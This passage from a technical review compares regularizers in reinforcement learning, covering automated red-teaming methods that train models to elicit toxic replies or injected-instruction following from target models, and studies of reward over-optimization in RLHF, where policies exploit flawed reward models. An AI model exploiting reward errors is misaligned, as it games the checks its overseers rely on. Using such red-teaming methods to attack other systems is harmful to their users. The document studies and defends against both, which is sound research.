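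As expected, a heavier KL penalty preserved diversity here, whereas Kirk and colleagues found the opposite in summarization. But the penalty did so by holding down the success rate, and it could not restore the variety that supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

A developer could avoid the trade-off by generating a very large number of questions without any training. Perez and colleagues generated half a million this way, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies. The method works at that failure rate, but in a later experiment with another target model, only 0.1% of zero-shot prompts succeeded, so a developer would need far more to find the same number of failures.

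### A study that stacks all three kinds of term

Hong and colleagues asked whether extra terms could increase variety without this loss of success. Their red-team model was GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. In their main task, it received the first four words of a film review and added up to ten tokens. The target model, a GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews, then continued the text. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the continuation was toxic.

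The experiments used PPO with three random seeds, updated only two of the model's layers, and collected 100,000 test prompts per method. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, the entropy bonus 0.01, and each of the two novelty rewards 1.0. One novelty reward used SelfBLEU to compare wording, and the other used cosine similarity to compare meaning.

With these weights, the KL penalty does very little to discourage repetition. Suppose the policy always writes the same ten tokens, each with a probability of 1% under the reference model. The KL divergence is 10 · log 100, or about 46 nats, so the penalty subtracts only 0.046 from the policy's reward, while the toxicity reward can be as high as 1. A varied policy with 3 nats of entropy per token would gain 0.3 from the entropy bonus. The two novelty rewards would eventually lower the repetitive policy's reward by nearly 2 points, as its one phrase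 filled the record of earlier prompts.

The researchers measured success as the share of all prompts written during training whose replies exceeded a toxicity threshold, and reported it at a range of thresholds. To measure diversity, they drew 100 subsets of 100 successful prompts each and averaged the SelfBLEU and embedding scores over the subsets. Equal subset sizes matter because a method that finds more successful prompts would otherwise tend to look more repetitive.

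The baselines included reinforcement learning with only the KL penalty, and a method by Casper and colleagues (2023) that adds a reward for variety in the target's replies. On film reviews, all three methods succeeded about equally often, but the full set of terms gave much more varied prompts on both measures. Rewarding variety in the replies did not produce this gain. Hong and colleagues suggest that the Casper method compares replies only within the current batch, so the model can keep drawing the same replies in later batches.

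The researchers then tested targets that follow instructions, including a 7-billion-parameter model called Dolly. They applied the gibberish penalty to every reinforcement-learning method in these tasks. The full set of terms again produced more varied prompts than the baselines, and this time it also produced more successful ones at every threshold. The researchers think successful prompts are harder to find in this setting, so exploration helps the policy reach them at all. If so, part of the gain comes from a better path through training and not only from a different target distribution.

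A simpler count supports the claim about variety. In further tests on two stronger targets, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, each method generated 120,000 prompts. With all the terms, about 50,000 different prompts drew replies that the classifier rated above 0.9 for toxicity, compared with around 500 for the baselines. Reinforcement learning with only the KL penalty was also erratic, finding 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 such prompts across four seeds against GPT-3.5. None of these runs produced varied prompts that often drew toxic replies. The count doesn't depend on an embedding model, but it treats two prompts that differ by a single word as different.

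The least convincing result concerns Llama 2, which Meta had trained to avoid toxic replies. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from it, but most of the replies they print are confused objections that the question makes no sense. One denies that college football is a real activity, and the classifier gave it a 51% probability of being toxic. These may be faults worth knowing about, but few readers would call them toxic. Doubtful labels are not confined to Llama 2, since GPT-4 agreed with the training classifier on only about three quarters of a sample of replies in the Dolly experiment.

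### Other KL weights, temperatures and single terms

In Hong and colleagues' experiments on the film-review task, adjusting the KL weight did not replace the extra terms. They tried weights above and below 0.001 using only the KL penalty, and none matched the full method on both success and diversity. Heavier penalties gave more diversity and less success, as in the earlier work by Perez and colleagues.

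Training the KL-only model at higher sampling temperatures increased diversity, but even at a temperature of 2.0 it was well below what the full method achieved at 0.7. So, for the weights and temperatures tested, the entropy bonus and novelty rewards together added diversity that the KL penalty alone did not provide.

These sweeps test the full method, so the researchers also added the terms to the KL penalty in different combinations to separate their effects. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased embedding diversity and success but had no effect on SelfBLEU diversity. The novelty rewards increased diversity more, and the SelfBLEU reward improved both diversity measures. Using all three terms produced the highest diversity, with about the same success as the other combinations. Hong and colleagues describe the gains as combining "additively".

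The entropy bonus affected only the measure of diversity in meaning, not SelfBLEU diversity. This is odd because an entropy bonus rewards new wording even when the idea stays the same, as in the earlier example of a thousand paraphrases, so one would expect it to affect SelfBLEU diversity first. The effect was slight and there were only three seeds, so it may be chance.

The SelfBLEU reward affects both measures because a policy eventually runs out of new phrases for one subject and has to find another. The two novelty rewards therefore overlap in practice, even though a policy could satisfy either without the other.

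A separate study of the weights casts some doubt on how much the entropy bonus contributes. With the novelty rewards in place, success and diversity were generally similar at all the entropy weights tested below 1.0. If the bonus contributed much, changing its weight should have had a larger effect. Both novelty rewards worked best at a weight of 1.0, which the researchers attribute to the novelty and toxicity rewards having the same range.

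The experiment also cannot support the word "additively". The evidence is a set of curves of diversity against toxicity threshold, with no estimate of how the terms interact. A curve that is highest with every term present is equally consistent with additive effects and with largely overlapping ones. The ablation also has no run without the KL penalty, so it does not show whether the penalty still helped once the other terms were present.

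The choice of measures also favors the novelty rewards. SelfBLEU diversity is almost the same as the SelfBLEU reward shifted by a constant, and embedding diversity has the same relation to the cosine reward. An improvement on these measures shows that the optimizer worked, but it doesn't establish that the prompts cover more faults. For that, researchers need measures that the red-team model was not trained on. They also need to know whether the result extends beyond a small model writing ten tokens.

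### A rerun at matched success rates

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *DiveR-CT*, reran the comparison while developing their own method. Their red-team model and target were both GPT-2 models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each run produced 512,000 test prompts, and they ran each method with three seeds. They compared diversity only among methods with similar success rates, so a method could not look more varied merely because it succeeded less often.

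| Method | Success rate | SelfBLEU diversity | Embedding diversity | Vendi score, n-grams | Vendi score, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Hong and colleagues' terms | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.526 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 | 0.728 | 0.110 |
| Hong and colleagues' terms, lower toxicity weight | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 | 0.559 | 0.084 |
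| DiveR-CT, lower threshold | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.964 | 0.123 |

Higher is better in every column, and the Vendi scores are scaled from 0 to 1. The runs were nearly equally successful, but adding the entropy bonus and novelty rewards raised every diversity measure by far more than the variation between seeds. This comparison also added a gibberish penalty, which the KL-only run lacked. But a penalty for unnatural text would not by itself produce a tenfold gain in variety, so the original study's main result still holds.

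Zhao and colleagues list an entropy weight of 0.001, a tenth of the original. Diversity still rose greatly with this small entropy bonus, which is another sign that the novelty rewards account for most of the gain.

Two of their tests don't rely on the quantities that the novelty rewards optimize. In one, they measured how closely the successful prompts resembled harmful queries that other researchers had collected. The average overlap in wording was 0.021 with only the KL penalty, 0.043 with Hong and colleagues' terms, and 0.053 with DiveR-CT. Zero-shot prompts scored far higher, at 0.170, so reinforcement learning still moved the model away from the way people write.

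The other test measured whether the red-team prompts could make the target model safer, which is closer to what developers want. The researchers fine-tuned the target on a mixture of ordinary instructions and successful red-team prompts paired with refusals, then tested it on three sets of harmful requests. Prompts from the run with Hong and colleagues' terms made the target safer than prompts from the KL-only run did, and prompts from DiveR-CT made it safer still. The target's general abilities did not suffer. This is the best evidence that the added variety is useful, although the target was again a small model.

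### Novelty rewards that wear out, and weights that don't transfer

DiveR-CT keeps the KL penalty, the entropy bonus and both kinds of novelty reward, but changes how semantic novelty is measured and how toxicity enters the objective.

Hong and colleagues' cosine reward uses a prompt's average similarity to all earlier prompts, which responds more slowly to repetition as the record grows. If the record holds 90,000 prompts, the policy can write a new, unrelated prompt 10,000 times before that prompt's average similarity to the record reaches 0.1. Zhao and colleagues found that runs with this reward tended to drift in one direction and repeat prompts that were far from the rest. Their version averages over only the 16 most similar earlier prompts, so the reward reaches its minimum after 16 copies.

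DiveR-CT also tests a version of its method that uses the original average over the whole record. That version had the highest embedding diversity, 0.411 against 0.391, but did slightly worse on the other three diversity measures. This would be expected if a reward improves its own metric more than it improves variety in general. With three seeds, though, none of these differences is much larger than its uncertainty.

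In the original method, the policy always gets a higher reward for a more toxic reply. DiveR-CT instead sets a required average level of toxicity. An adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises when the policy is below that level and falls when it is above. Once the policy meets the requirement, it can optimize for novelty. The researchers argue that a reply rated 0.96 is hardly more useful to a tester than one rated 0.83, since both reveal a fault and the classifier may have ranked them in the wrong order.

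The difference between fixed and adjustable weights became important with stronger targets, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With its usual weights, Hong and colleagues' method kept its diversity, but its success rate fell sharply, to below that of the KL-only run. A novel prompt earns its full novelty reward whether or not it works, so when success is rare, the policy can earn a high reward by writing novel prompts that draw harmless replies. DiveR-CT's adjustable weight prevented this, and the method matched the KL-only run's success rate while producing more varied prompts.

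This result limits the claim that novelty rewards leave attack success unchanged. That claim held against weak targets, with reward weights suited to those targets. Hong and colleagues had anticipated this problem and suggested adjusting the weights automatically.

### Removing the KL penalty

None of these experiments removed the KL penalty. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did, in a benchmark that reimplements five red-teaming methods with the same PPO code. Sharing the code helps keep small differences in implementation from being mistaken for differences between objectives. Batch size alone visibly affected the results, and batches of 256 prompts did better than smaller ones in most of the experiments. All the red-team models were GPT-2, with 50,000 prompts per run and three seeds.

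The main ablation concerns the KL penalty and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. For example, a matrix with 768 rows and columns has 589,824 entries, but a correction of rank 32 has only 49,152 adjustable numbers, about 8% as many. Developers usually adopt LoRA to save memory, but it also restricts how the model can change, so it can act as a regularizer even though it adds no term to the reward.

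Zheng and colleagues scored each method by multiplying the toxicity and diversity of its prompts, after excluding gibberish. They tested the removal of these two restraints on their version of Hong and colleagues' method:

| KL penalty | LoRA | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | High score |
| No | Yes | Similar score |
| No | No | Much lower score |

They conclude that both the KL penalty and LoRA are necessary, but these results suggest that the penalty is not. Removing it made little difference while LoRA was in place, as we would expect if LoRA made the penalty redundant at these settings. The penalty was also weak to begin with, since its weight was 0.001, as in the original study. A heavier penalty might still help, as might the same penalty in a model without LoRA.

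The effect of removing LoRA is also hard to interpret, because the runs without it trained only the last two blocks of the network. The third row therefore differs from the second both in which parts of the model could change and in how freely they could change. A fairer test would apply LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning to the same layers, with and without the penalty.

In one ablation, Zheng and colleagues compared ways of updating the Lagrange multiplier that keeps gibberish below a fixed level. They found that the standard update is very sensitive to its learning rate, and that with a poor choice the multiplier oscillates and destabilizes training. Their alternative moves the multiplier towards 1 if the policy currently breaks the limit and towards 0 otherwise. This gave a steadier multiplier and fewer gibberish prompts, while toxicity stayed high. In their overall comparison, methods that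 used such a limit, including DiveR-CT, also did better than those with a fixed gibberish penalty.

The benchmark confirms that novelty rewards give a better balance of toxicity and diversity than reinforcement learning without them. It provides less evidence about the entropy bonus, because the bonus's weight stayed at 0.001 throughout. No method scored above 0.5 on the combined measure.

Zheng and colleagues also used the benchmark to test their own novelty reward, which is higher for a prompt when the density of earlier prompts around it is lower. This reward beat the existing methods by a wide margin on film reviews but only matched them on instructions. Since the benchmark also calculates diversity from the density of prompts, the wide margin is weak evidence that this reward is better than the others.

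### Separating topics from tactics

All of these methods use one general reward and leave the red-team model to find its own subjects. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) supplied the subjects in advance. A language model wrote a large and varied list of goals, or extracted them from an existing collection of human red-teaming attempts. Each goal came with its own yes-or-no question for judging whether the target's reply had met it. The red-team model then trained on all the goals.

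A prompt that meets one goal usually earns nothing for another, so the policy can't get a high average reward by collapsing to a single successful prompt. Another reward term favors prompts that stay close to an example written for their goal. Like a KL penalty, this term keeps the policy near a starting point, but the starting point differs for each goal.

These measures scored well on the usual diversity metrics. But when Beutel and colleagues read the prompts, they saw that the model often used the same few tactics for very different goals. An embedding that mainly captures subject matter would miss this repetition, because it places requests on different subjects far apart even if they use the same tactic.

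In one study, the red-team model made several attempts in a row at each goal. It could see its earlier attempts and was rewarded for new ones that both succeeded and differed from them, mainly in style and tactics. Comparing attempts only within the current sequence also avoids the problem of an ever-growing record, because each new attempt is a large part of what the next one must differ from.

Beutel and colleagues tested whether the system could draw unsafe replies from the target and whether it could make the target follow instructions hidden in outside material, such as a tool's output. They report that its successful prompts were considerably more varied than those of earlier general methods. The baselines included Hong and colleagues' method, but the new system differs from it in its goals, rewards and sequence of attempts, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

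The intermediate result is more informative about combining regularizers. Varied goals produced variety in subject matter, but variety in tactics still required the reward for differing from past attempts. That reward need not conflict with the reward for staying near an example, because a prompt can keep the example's subject while approaching it in a new way.

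## Combining safeguards against a flawed reward in RLHF

In RLHF, the reward model learns from human comparisons of a limited set of outputs, and its scores are reliable only for similar outputs. Training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, which is increasingly text unlike anything the reward model learned from. The outputs improve at first, but past some point they get worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimization. The KL penalty is the usual protection against it. Developers also use other safeguards, some of which have effects that adjusting the KL weight can't produce.

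### A rising score and falling quality

Measuring over-optimization with human raters is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in their place. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90% of those labels. The researchers then trained policies to maximize a proxy's score and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under PPO closely followed

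R = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score starts at 0, peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is about 20 nats, and returns to 0 at about 148 nats. If the formula holds that far, the whole gain is gone at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, whatever the values of a and b.

Gold scores were better when the proxy reward model was larger or trained on more comparisons. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

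Random noise in the reward model cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A policy that raises the proxy score by 2 points then raises the true quality by 1 point on average, because half of the increase is noise. True quality rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. Since Gao and colleagues did see it fall, the reward model's errors must be more systematic or more extreme than this kind of noise.

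### Early stopping in place of the KL penalty

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A heavier penalty made the gold score settle earlier, but a developer could reach the same gold score at the same KL divergence by training without a penalty and stopping at the right moment.

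This is a direct case of redundancy, at least as judged by the trade-off between gold score and distance. The penalized policies still had higher proxy scores at a given KL divergence, but their gold scores were no higher. The higher proxy scores are expected, since the penalty's objective favors getting as much reward as possible for each nat of distance.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO's clipping also restrains the policy by slowing its drift from one update to the next. Gao and colleagues do not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty.

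Early stopping also requires a developer to measure true quality repeatedly during training, because the proxy score keeps rising and can't show when to stop. A penalized run tends to settle at some distance from the reference model, which makes the stopping time less critical, but the developer then has to find the right penalty weight.

### Entropy without a KL penalty

An entropy bonus is a much poorer substitute for the KL penalty. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) used RLOO and a learned reward model to train Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of −(λ/T) · log π(y) for a summary y of T tokens. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare each model's summaries with the reference summaries.

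| Model | Regularizer | Learning rate | Summaries preferred to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | supervised model, before RLHF | – | 30–35% |
| 1B | KL penalty, well tuned | 10⁻⁶ | 50–55% |
| 1B | entropy bonus, every weight tested | 10⁻⁶ | over-optimized |
| 1B | none | 10⁻⁷ | about 50% |
| 2.8B | entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ or 5 × 10⁻⁸ | below the supervised model |
| 2.8B | KL penalty | 10⁻⁶ | strong |

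At the lower learning rate, the 1B model also did reasonably well with an entropy bonus. But it did about as well without one, so the small steps, which act much like early stopping, explain the result. The larger model collapsed even with small steps, although its entropy runs ended at almost the same KL divergence from the reference model as the 1B runs, which did not collapse. Reducing PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001 did not prevent the collapse either.

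An entropy bonus gives no protection against a flawed reward because it depends only on the policy's own probabilities. Suppose the policy gives two outputs a probability of 1% each. The reference model also gives the first 1%, but it gives the second, a strange text that the reward model overrates, only 10⁻²⁰. A KL penalty with β = 0.05 subtracts nothing from the first output's reward and 0.05 · log(10¹⁸), or 2.07 points, from the second's. The entropy bonus is the same for both.

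Higher entropy may even make over-optimization worse. Entropy fell and then leveled off in the successful runs, but rose in the over-optimized ones. The rise could be a symptom of collapse rather than a cause, so Çağatan and Akgün also tried penalizing entropy. The penalty prevented over-optimization in the 1B model, even at the higher learning rate, but in the 2.8B model it either stalled learning or failed to prevent the collapse.

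An entropy bonus therefore can't replace the KL penalty when the reward is a learned model that the policy can exploit. The experiment isn't evidence against using both, because no run combined them. It also tested only two small models on one task.

The entropy objective worked better when training used a fixed set of preference pairs. Çağatan and Akgün show that it leads to SimPO, a method similar to DPO but without a reference model. SimPO did well on the same summaries at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, but at 10⁻⁶, which suits DPO, it over-optimized at every setting they tried. As with Soft Preference Learning, the readable pairs probably provide some of the restraint that the objective lacks.

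### When the KL penalty fails too

A KL penalty helps protect the policy from a flawed reward by penalizing outputs that the original model would rarely produce. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection can fail when the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

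A flawed reward can be modeled as true utility plus an error. The error is light-tailed if, among the reference model's outputs, the probability of an error falls at least exponentially with its size, as in a normal distribution. It is heavy-tailed if the probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose a policy matches the reference model except that, with probability 10/t, it produces an output whose error exceeds t. Its average reward rises by about 10 or more. The table shows the KL divergence this requires when the reference model produces errors above t with probability 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) or e^(−t) (light-tailed).

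| Error size t | Share of outputs exploiting the error | KL, heavy-tailed | KL, light-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same extra reward at almost zero KL divergence by exploiting larger errors less often. Its other outputs are unchanged, so it is practically no more useful than the reference model. Raising β doesn't help, because the KL penalty still shrinks towards zero at any fixed β. The target distribution derived earlier doesn't exist in this case, since the sum Z of π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/β) is infinite at every β.

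Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, then the utility of the optimal policy grows without bound as β approaches zero.

They then tested which case describes real reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B, and had Starling score 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that Starling overrates. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model but would raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. The exploitation in the table requires far less divergence for the reward it gains.

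So catastrophic Goodhart could occur with some reward models, but it doesn't describe these two. Any real model with a limited output length also has a largest possible error, so the infinities are an idealization. Even where the problem exists, reinforcement learning would have to sample the rare outputs before it could reinforce them. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the problem altogether, so a cap on the reward is an easy addition to the KL penalty.

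The reassuring theorem doesn't match practice either. It implies that lowering β far enough always helps, but Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall as policies moved further from the initial model. Kwa and colleagues think the mismatch comes from the theorem's independence assumption. The errors of real reward models correlate with features of the text, such as length, and a policy can learn to produce those features.

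### Several reward models instead of one

Training several reward models and checking where they disagree targets the reward errors directly. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The scores below are invented, and the last column shows the mean minus 0.1 times the variance.

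| Output | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Bad answer that fools all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.00 |

The mean still ranks the second answer above the first, while the two conservative rules rank them correctly. None of the rules flags the third answer, because the models give it similar scores.

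Coste and colleagues used a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They flipped a quarter of the training labels in some runs to imitate disagreement between human raters. These are their PPO results with the noisy labels:

| Reward | KL weight | Over-optimization | Cost in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.2 | eliminated | significant |
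| Lowest score or variance penalty | 0 | reduced | – |
| Lowest score or variance penalty | 0.01 | prevented | none notable |

Used alone, the KL penalty needed twenty times the weight to be effective. A penalty that heavy limits real improvements as well as false ones. Suppose two answers were equally likely at the start and one scores half a point higher. In the target distribution, the higher-scoring answer is about 12 times as likely as the other at β = 0.2, and 5 × 10²¹ times as likely at β = 0.01. An ensemble lowers the reward only where its members disagree, which leaves the policy freer elsewhere.

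This comparison meets the test for redundancy better than most. Coste and colleagues trained each method at several KL weights, and the conservative ensembles matched or beat the average single reward model at every one. In their main comparison, they used three seeds and gave each method the KL weight that worked best for it. Most of their other PPO runs used only one seed, and the gold score came from a model rather than from people.

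*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies a weakness in the KL penalty that an ensemble of reward models can address. Suppose the policy writes a bad answer that has a probability of 0.1% under the policy and 1% under the reference model. The log ratio is negative, so the KL term adds 2.3β to the reward for that answer. If the reward model also overrates the answer, neither term discourages it, but a penalty for disagreement among reward models would still apply.

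One study built an ensemble with fewer resources by keeping one reward model and training several low-rank corrections to it. The corrections tended to resemble each other, so the researchers added a term to the training loss that encourages them to differ. With Llama 2 7B, a single fully fine-tuned reward model predicted human preferences with 68.5% accuracy. The ensemble reached 71.0% without the added term and 72.0% with it, while training about 1.25% of the parameters.

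Zhai and colleagues found that, even with a KL penalty, training on the ensemble's mean reward led to over-optimization in summarization. Subtracting the standard deviation of the members' rewards eliminated it. They used the same ensemble with and without this uncertainty penalty, across four seeds, so the comparison isolates the penalty's effect. But they do not report retuning the KL weight for the runs without the uncertainty penalty. Their comparison with ordinary RLHF is harder to interpret because the reward models also differed. They also warn that the uncertainty penalty may discourage good but unfamiliar answers.

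### Errors that every reward model shares

Coste and colleagues trained their conservative ensembles on labels from a gold model. Results with human preferences are less favorable. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained model make similar mistakes. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model.

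Reward model ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately. When the researchers picked the best of many sampled summaries, it beat the supervised model's summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. These figures are for the largest reward models, and the ensembles averaged their members' scores.

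Eisenstein and colleagues trained every RLHF policy roughly to convergence at a range of KL weights. Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than either alternative, so here too the ensemble provides a benefit that retuning the KL penalty does not. Some over-optimization remained, and it was more apparent when the evaluation used a judge model that had not learned from the same preferences as the reward models. This suggests that evaluations with a related reward model can overstate a policy's quality.

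The remaining failures were patterns that all the reward models scored highly. The share of chat answers in list form rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% after RLHF. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, which made errors less likely but the summaries less useful.

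A KL penalty is a weak defense against such habits as well. If the reference model writes lists 8% of the time, raising that to 50% requires a KL divergence of only 0.61 nats, provided the policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among lists and among non-lists. With β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.006 points, which a slight preference for lists in the reward model easily outweighs. The KL penalty is good at excluding text that the reference model almost never writes, but lists are ordinary.

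*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) formally analyzes two cases for a growing ensemble of reward models. If the models' errors average out to zero, the policy converges to the one the true reward would give. If the models share a bias, it converges to the one the biased average would give. Adding more models of the same kind therefore can't correct a shared bias, such as a preference for lists.

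Directly penalizing a known habit, such as writing long answers, can also fail. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that DPO and similar methods also over-optimize, in a pattern that fits Gao and colleagues' formula. Adding a length penalty changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not relieve the over-optimization and may have made it worse. The comparison covered a range of KL divergences, so a poor choice of KL weight doesn't explain the failure. A policy that can no longer gain reward by writing more may instead exploit another feature that the reward model scores highly.

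### Mixing pretraining data into PPO

A policy can also get worse at things the reward never measures. OpenAI encountered this with InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Human raters liked its answers, but PPO lowered its scores on several standard tests, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuADv2 and DROP. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the solution, which was to continue ordinary pretraining alongside PPO:

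J(π) = E[R(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) + γ · E[log π(x)]

The last average is over texts x from the pretraining data. The developers used β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8, with eight pretraining examples for every output generated in PPO.

Mathematically, the new term is another KL penalty. Apart from a constant, the average of −log π(x) over the pretraining data is the forward KL divergence from the distribution of that data to the model. The term isn't redundant, because it covers a much wider range of text than the ordinary KL penalty, which compares the policy with the reference model only on the RLHF prompts and the policy's own answers to them. A model could match the reference model perfectly on those and still lose its ability to answer questions about a passage.

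The developers compared raising the pretraining weight with raising the KL weight. They found a pretraining weight that reversed the declines on SQuADv2 and DROP with very little reduction in reward. Raising the KL weight reduced the reward significantly, and no KL weight they tried fully restored either score. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results. Few comparisons of regularizers vary both the KL weight and the reference model.

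Even with pretraining data added, InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on those two tests and on translation. Adding the data also doubled the training time. It isn't a defense against over-optimization in the usual sense, because the reward model was as exploitable as before, and human ratings changed little.

### Adding a chi-squared penalty

The KL penalty charges for the logarithm of a probability ratio, and logarithms grow slowly. That is how rare, hugely overrated outputs can get past it. The chi-squared divergence grows much faster:

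χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ Σ π_ref(y) · (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²

Huang and colleagues proposed a version of DPO in 2025 that brings this divergence into the objective. To see what it adds to KL, suppose both penalties have weight β, and let z be the ratio of an output's probability under the target to its probability under the reference model. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

R(y) = β · (z + log z) + constant

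The term z does not appear when the KL penalty is used alone. The next table uses β = 0.1 and gives the reward an output needs, relative to an output whose probability stays the same.

| Change in probability | KL penalty only | KL and chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times less likely | −0.69 | −0.79 |
| 10 times more likely | +0.23 | +1.13 |
| 1,000 times more likely | +0.69 | +100.6 |

The chi-squared penalty makes it very hard to raise an output's probability a thousandfold, so an overrated output stays rare unless the error in its reward is enormous. But used alone, it would let the probability of a low-scoring output fall to exactly zero. The logarithm in the KL penalty prevents this because it goes to negative infinity as z approaches zero. Neither penalty alone, whatever its weight, gives the same target as the two combined.

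A chi-squared penalty also guards against the failure in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence fell to 0.0003 nats when the policy exploited errors above a million, but the same policy's chi-squared divergence is about 50 million. In general, as long as the errors have a finite variance, a policy can't gain much reward from them without a large chi-squared divergence. The drawback is that the penalty discourages excellent answers as much as overrated ones if the reference model rarely gives them.

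According to Çağatan and Akgün, Huang and colleagues reported that their method kept its performance over several passes through the data, while DPO collapsed after one. Çağatan and Akgün could not reproduce this result. They do not mention whether the original comparison retuned DPO's β. A larger β, which strengthens the KL penalty, might also have prevented the collapse, and the comparison would need to rule this out.

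### Averaged weights and low-rank updates

A developer can also restrain the policy without adding a term to the objective, by averaging the parameters of several reward models into one, which takes less compute to run than an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues note that later work has done this only with reward models that share their pretraining, and in their own tests such models made more similar mistakes than models pretrained separately. Averaging also removes the disagreement between members, so the developer can no longer subtract their variance from the reward. At best, the averaged model should behave like the mean of an ensemble. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, the mean needed a KL weight of 0.1 when labels were noisy, ten times the weight that the conservative rules needed.

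A different technique is to average the policy's own weights over training. InstructGPT's developers kept a running average in which each update retained 99.2% of the previous value, so it mostly reflected the last 125 or so updates. If the policy is drifting steadily away from the reference model, the average lags behind it, much as if training had stopped slightly earlier. Averaging also smooths out noise between updates. The developers used it together with the KL penalty in all their reinforcement learning, so their comparison of KL coefficients doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

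Low-rank adaptation restrains the policy by limiting how its weights can change. In the red-teaming benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, it made a very light KL penalty unnecessary, though they did not retune the penalty.

A KL penalty limits how far the output probabilities move, while low-rank adaptation limits the rank of the weight updates. A small low-rank update can still make one phrase nearly certain, because a low-rank matrix can represent a consistent push in a single direction. Low-rank adaptation may slow over-optimization, but it restricts useful changes in the outputs as well as harmful ones. When a policy is trained against a learned reward, using low-rank adaptation is therefore a poor reason to drop the KL penalty without first checking quality with an independent judge.

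## What the terms do during training

The target distributions derived earlier are what perfect training would produce. Real runs stop before reaching them, learn from noisy samples and follow whatever gradient the code computes, so two terms with the same target can still produce different models.

### KL to a fixed reference and KL to the previous policy

Besides a KL penalty towards the fixed reference model, a developer can penalize how far the policy has moved since its last update, as Schulman and colleagues did in their robotics experiments. Let η be the weight of this previous-policy penalty. If each update maximized the reward minus the penalty exactly, it would multiply every probability by e^(R/η) and rescale, just as in the derivation of the KL target. After k updates from a starting policy π₀, the result would be

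π_k(y) = π₀(y) · e^(k·R(y)/η) / Z

An ordinary KL penalty towards π₀ with weight η/k has the same target, so the effective penalty weakens with every update. The table uses the three-output example, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 for A, B and C, and a weight of 1 for both penalties.

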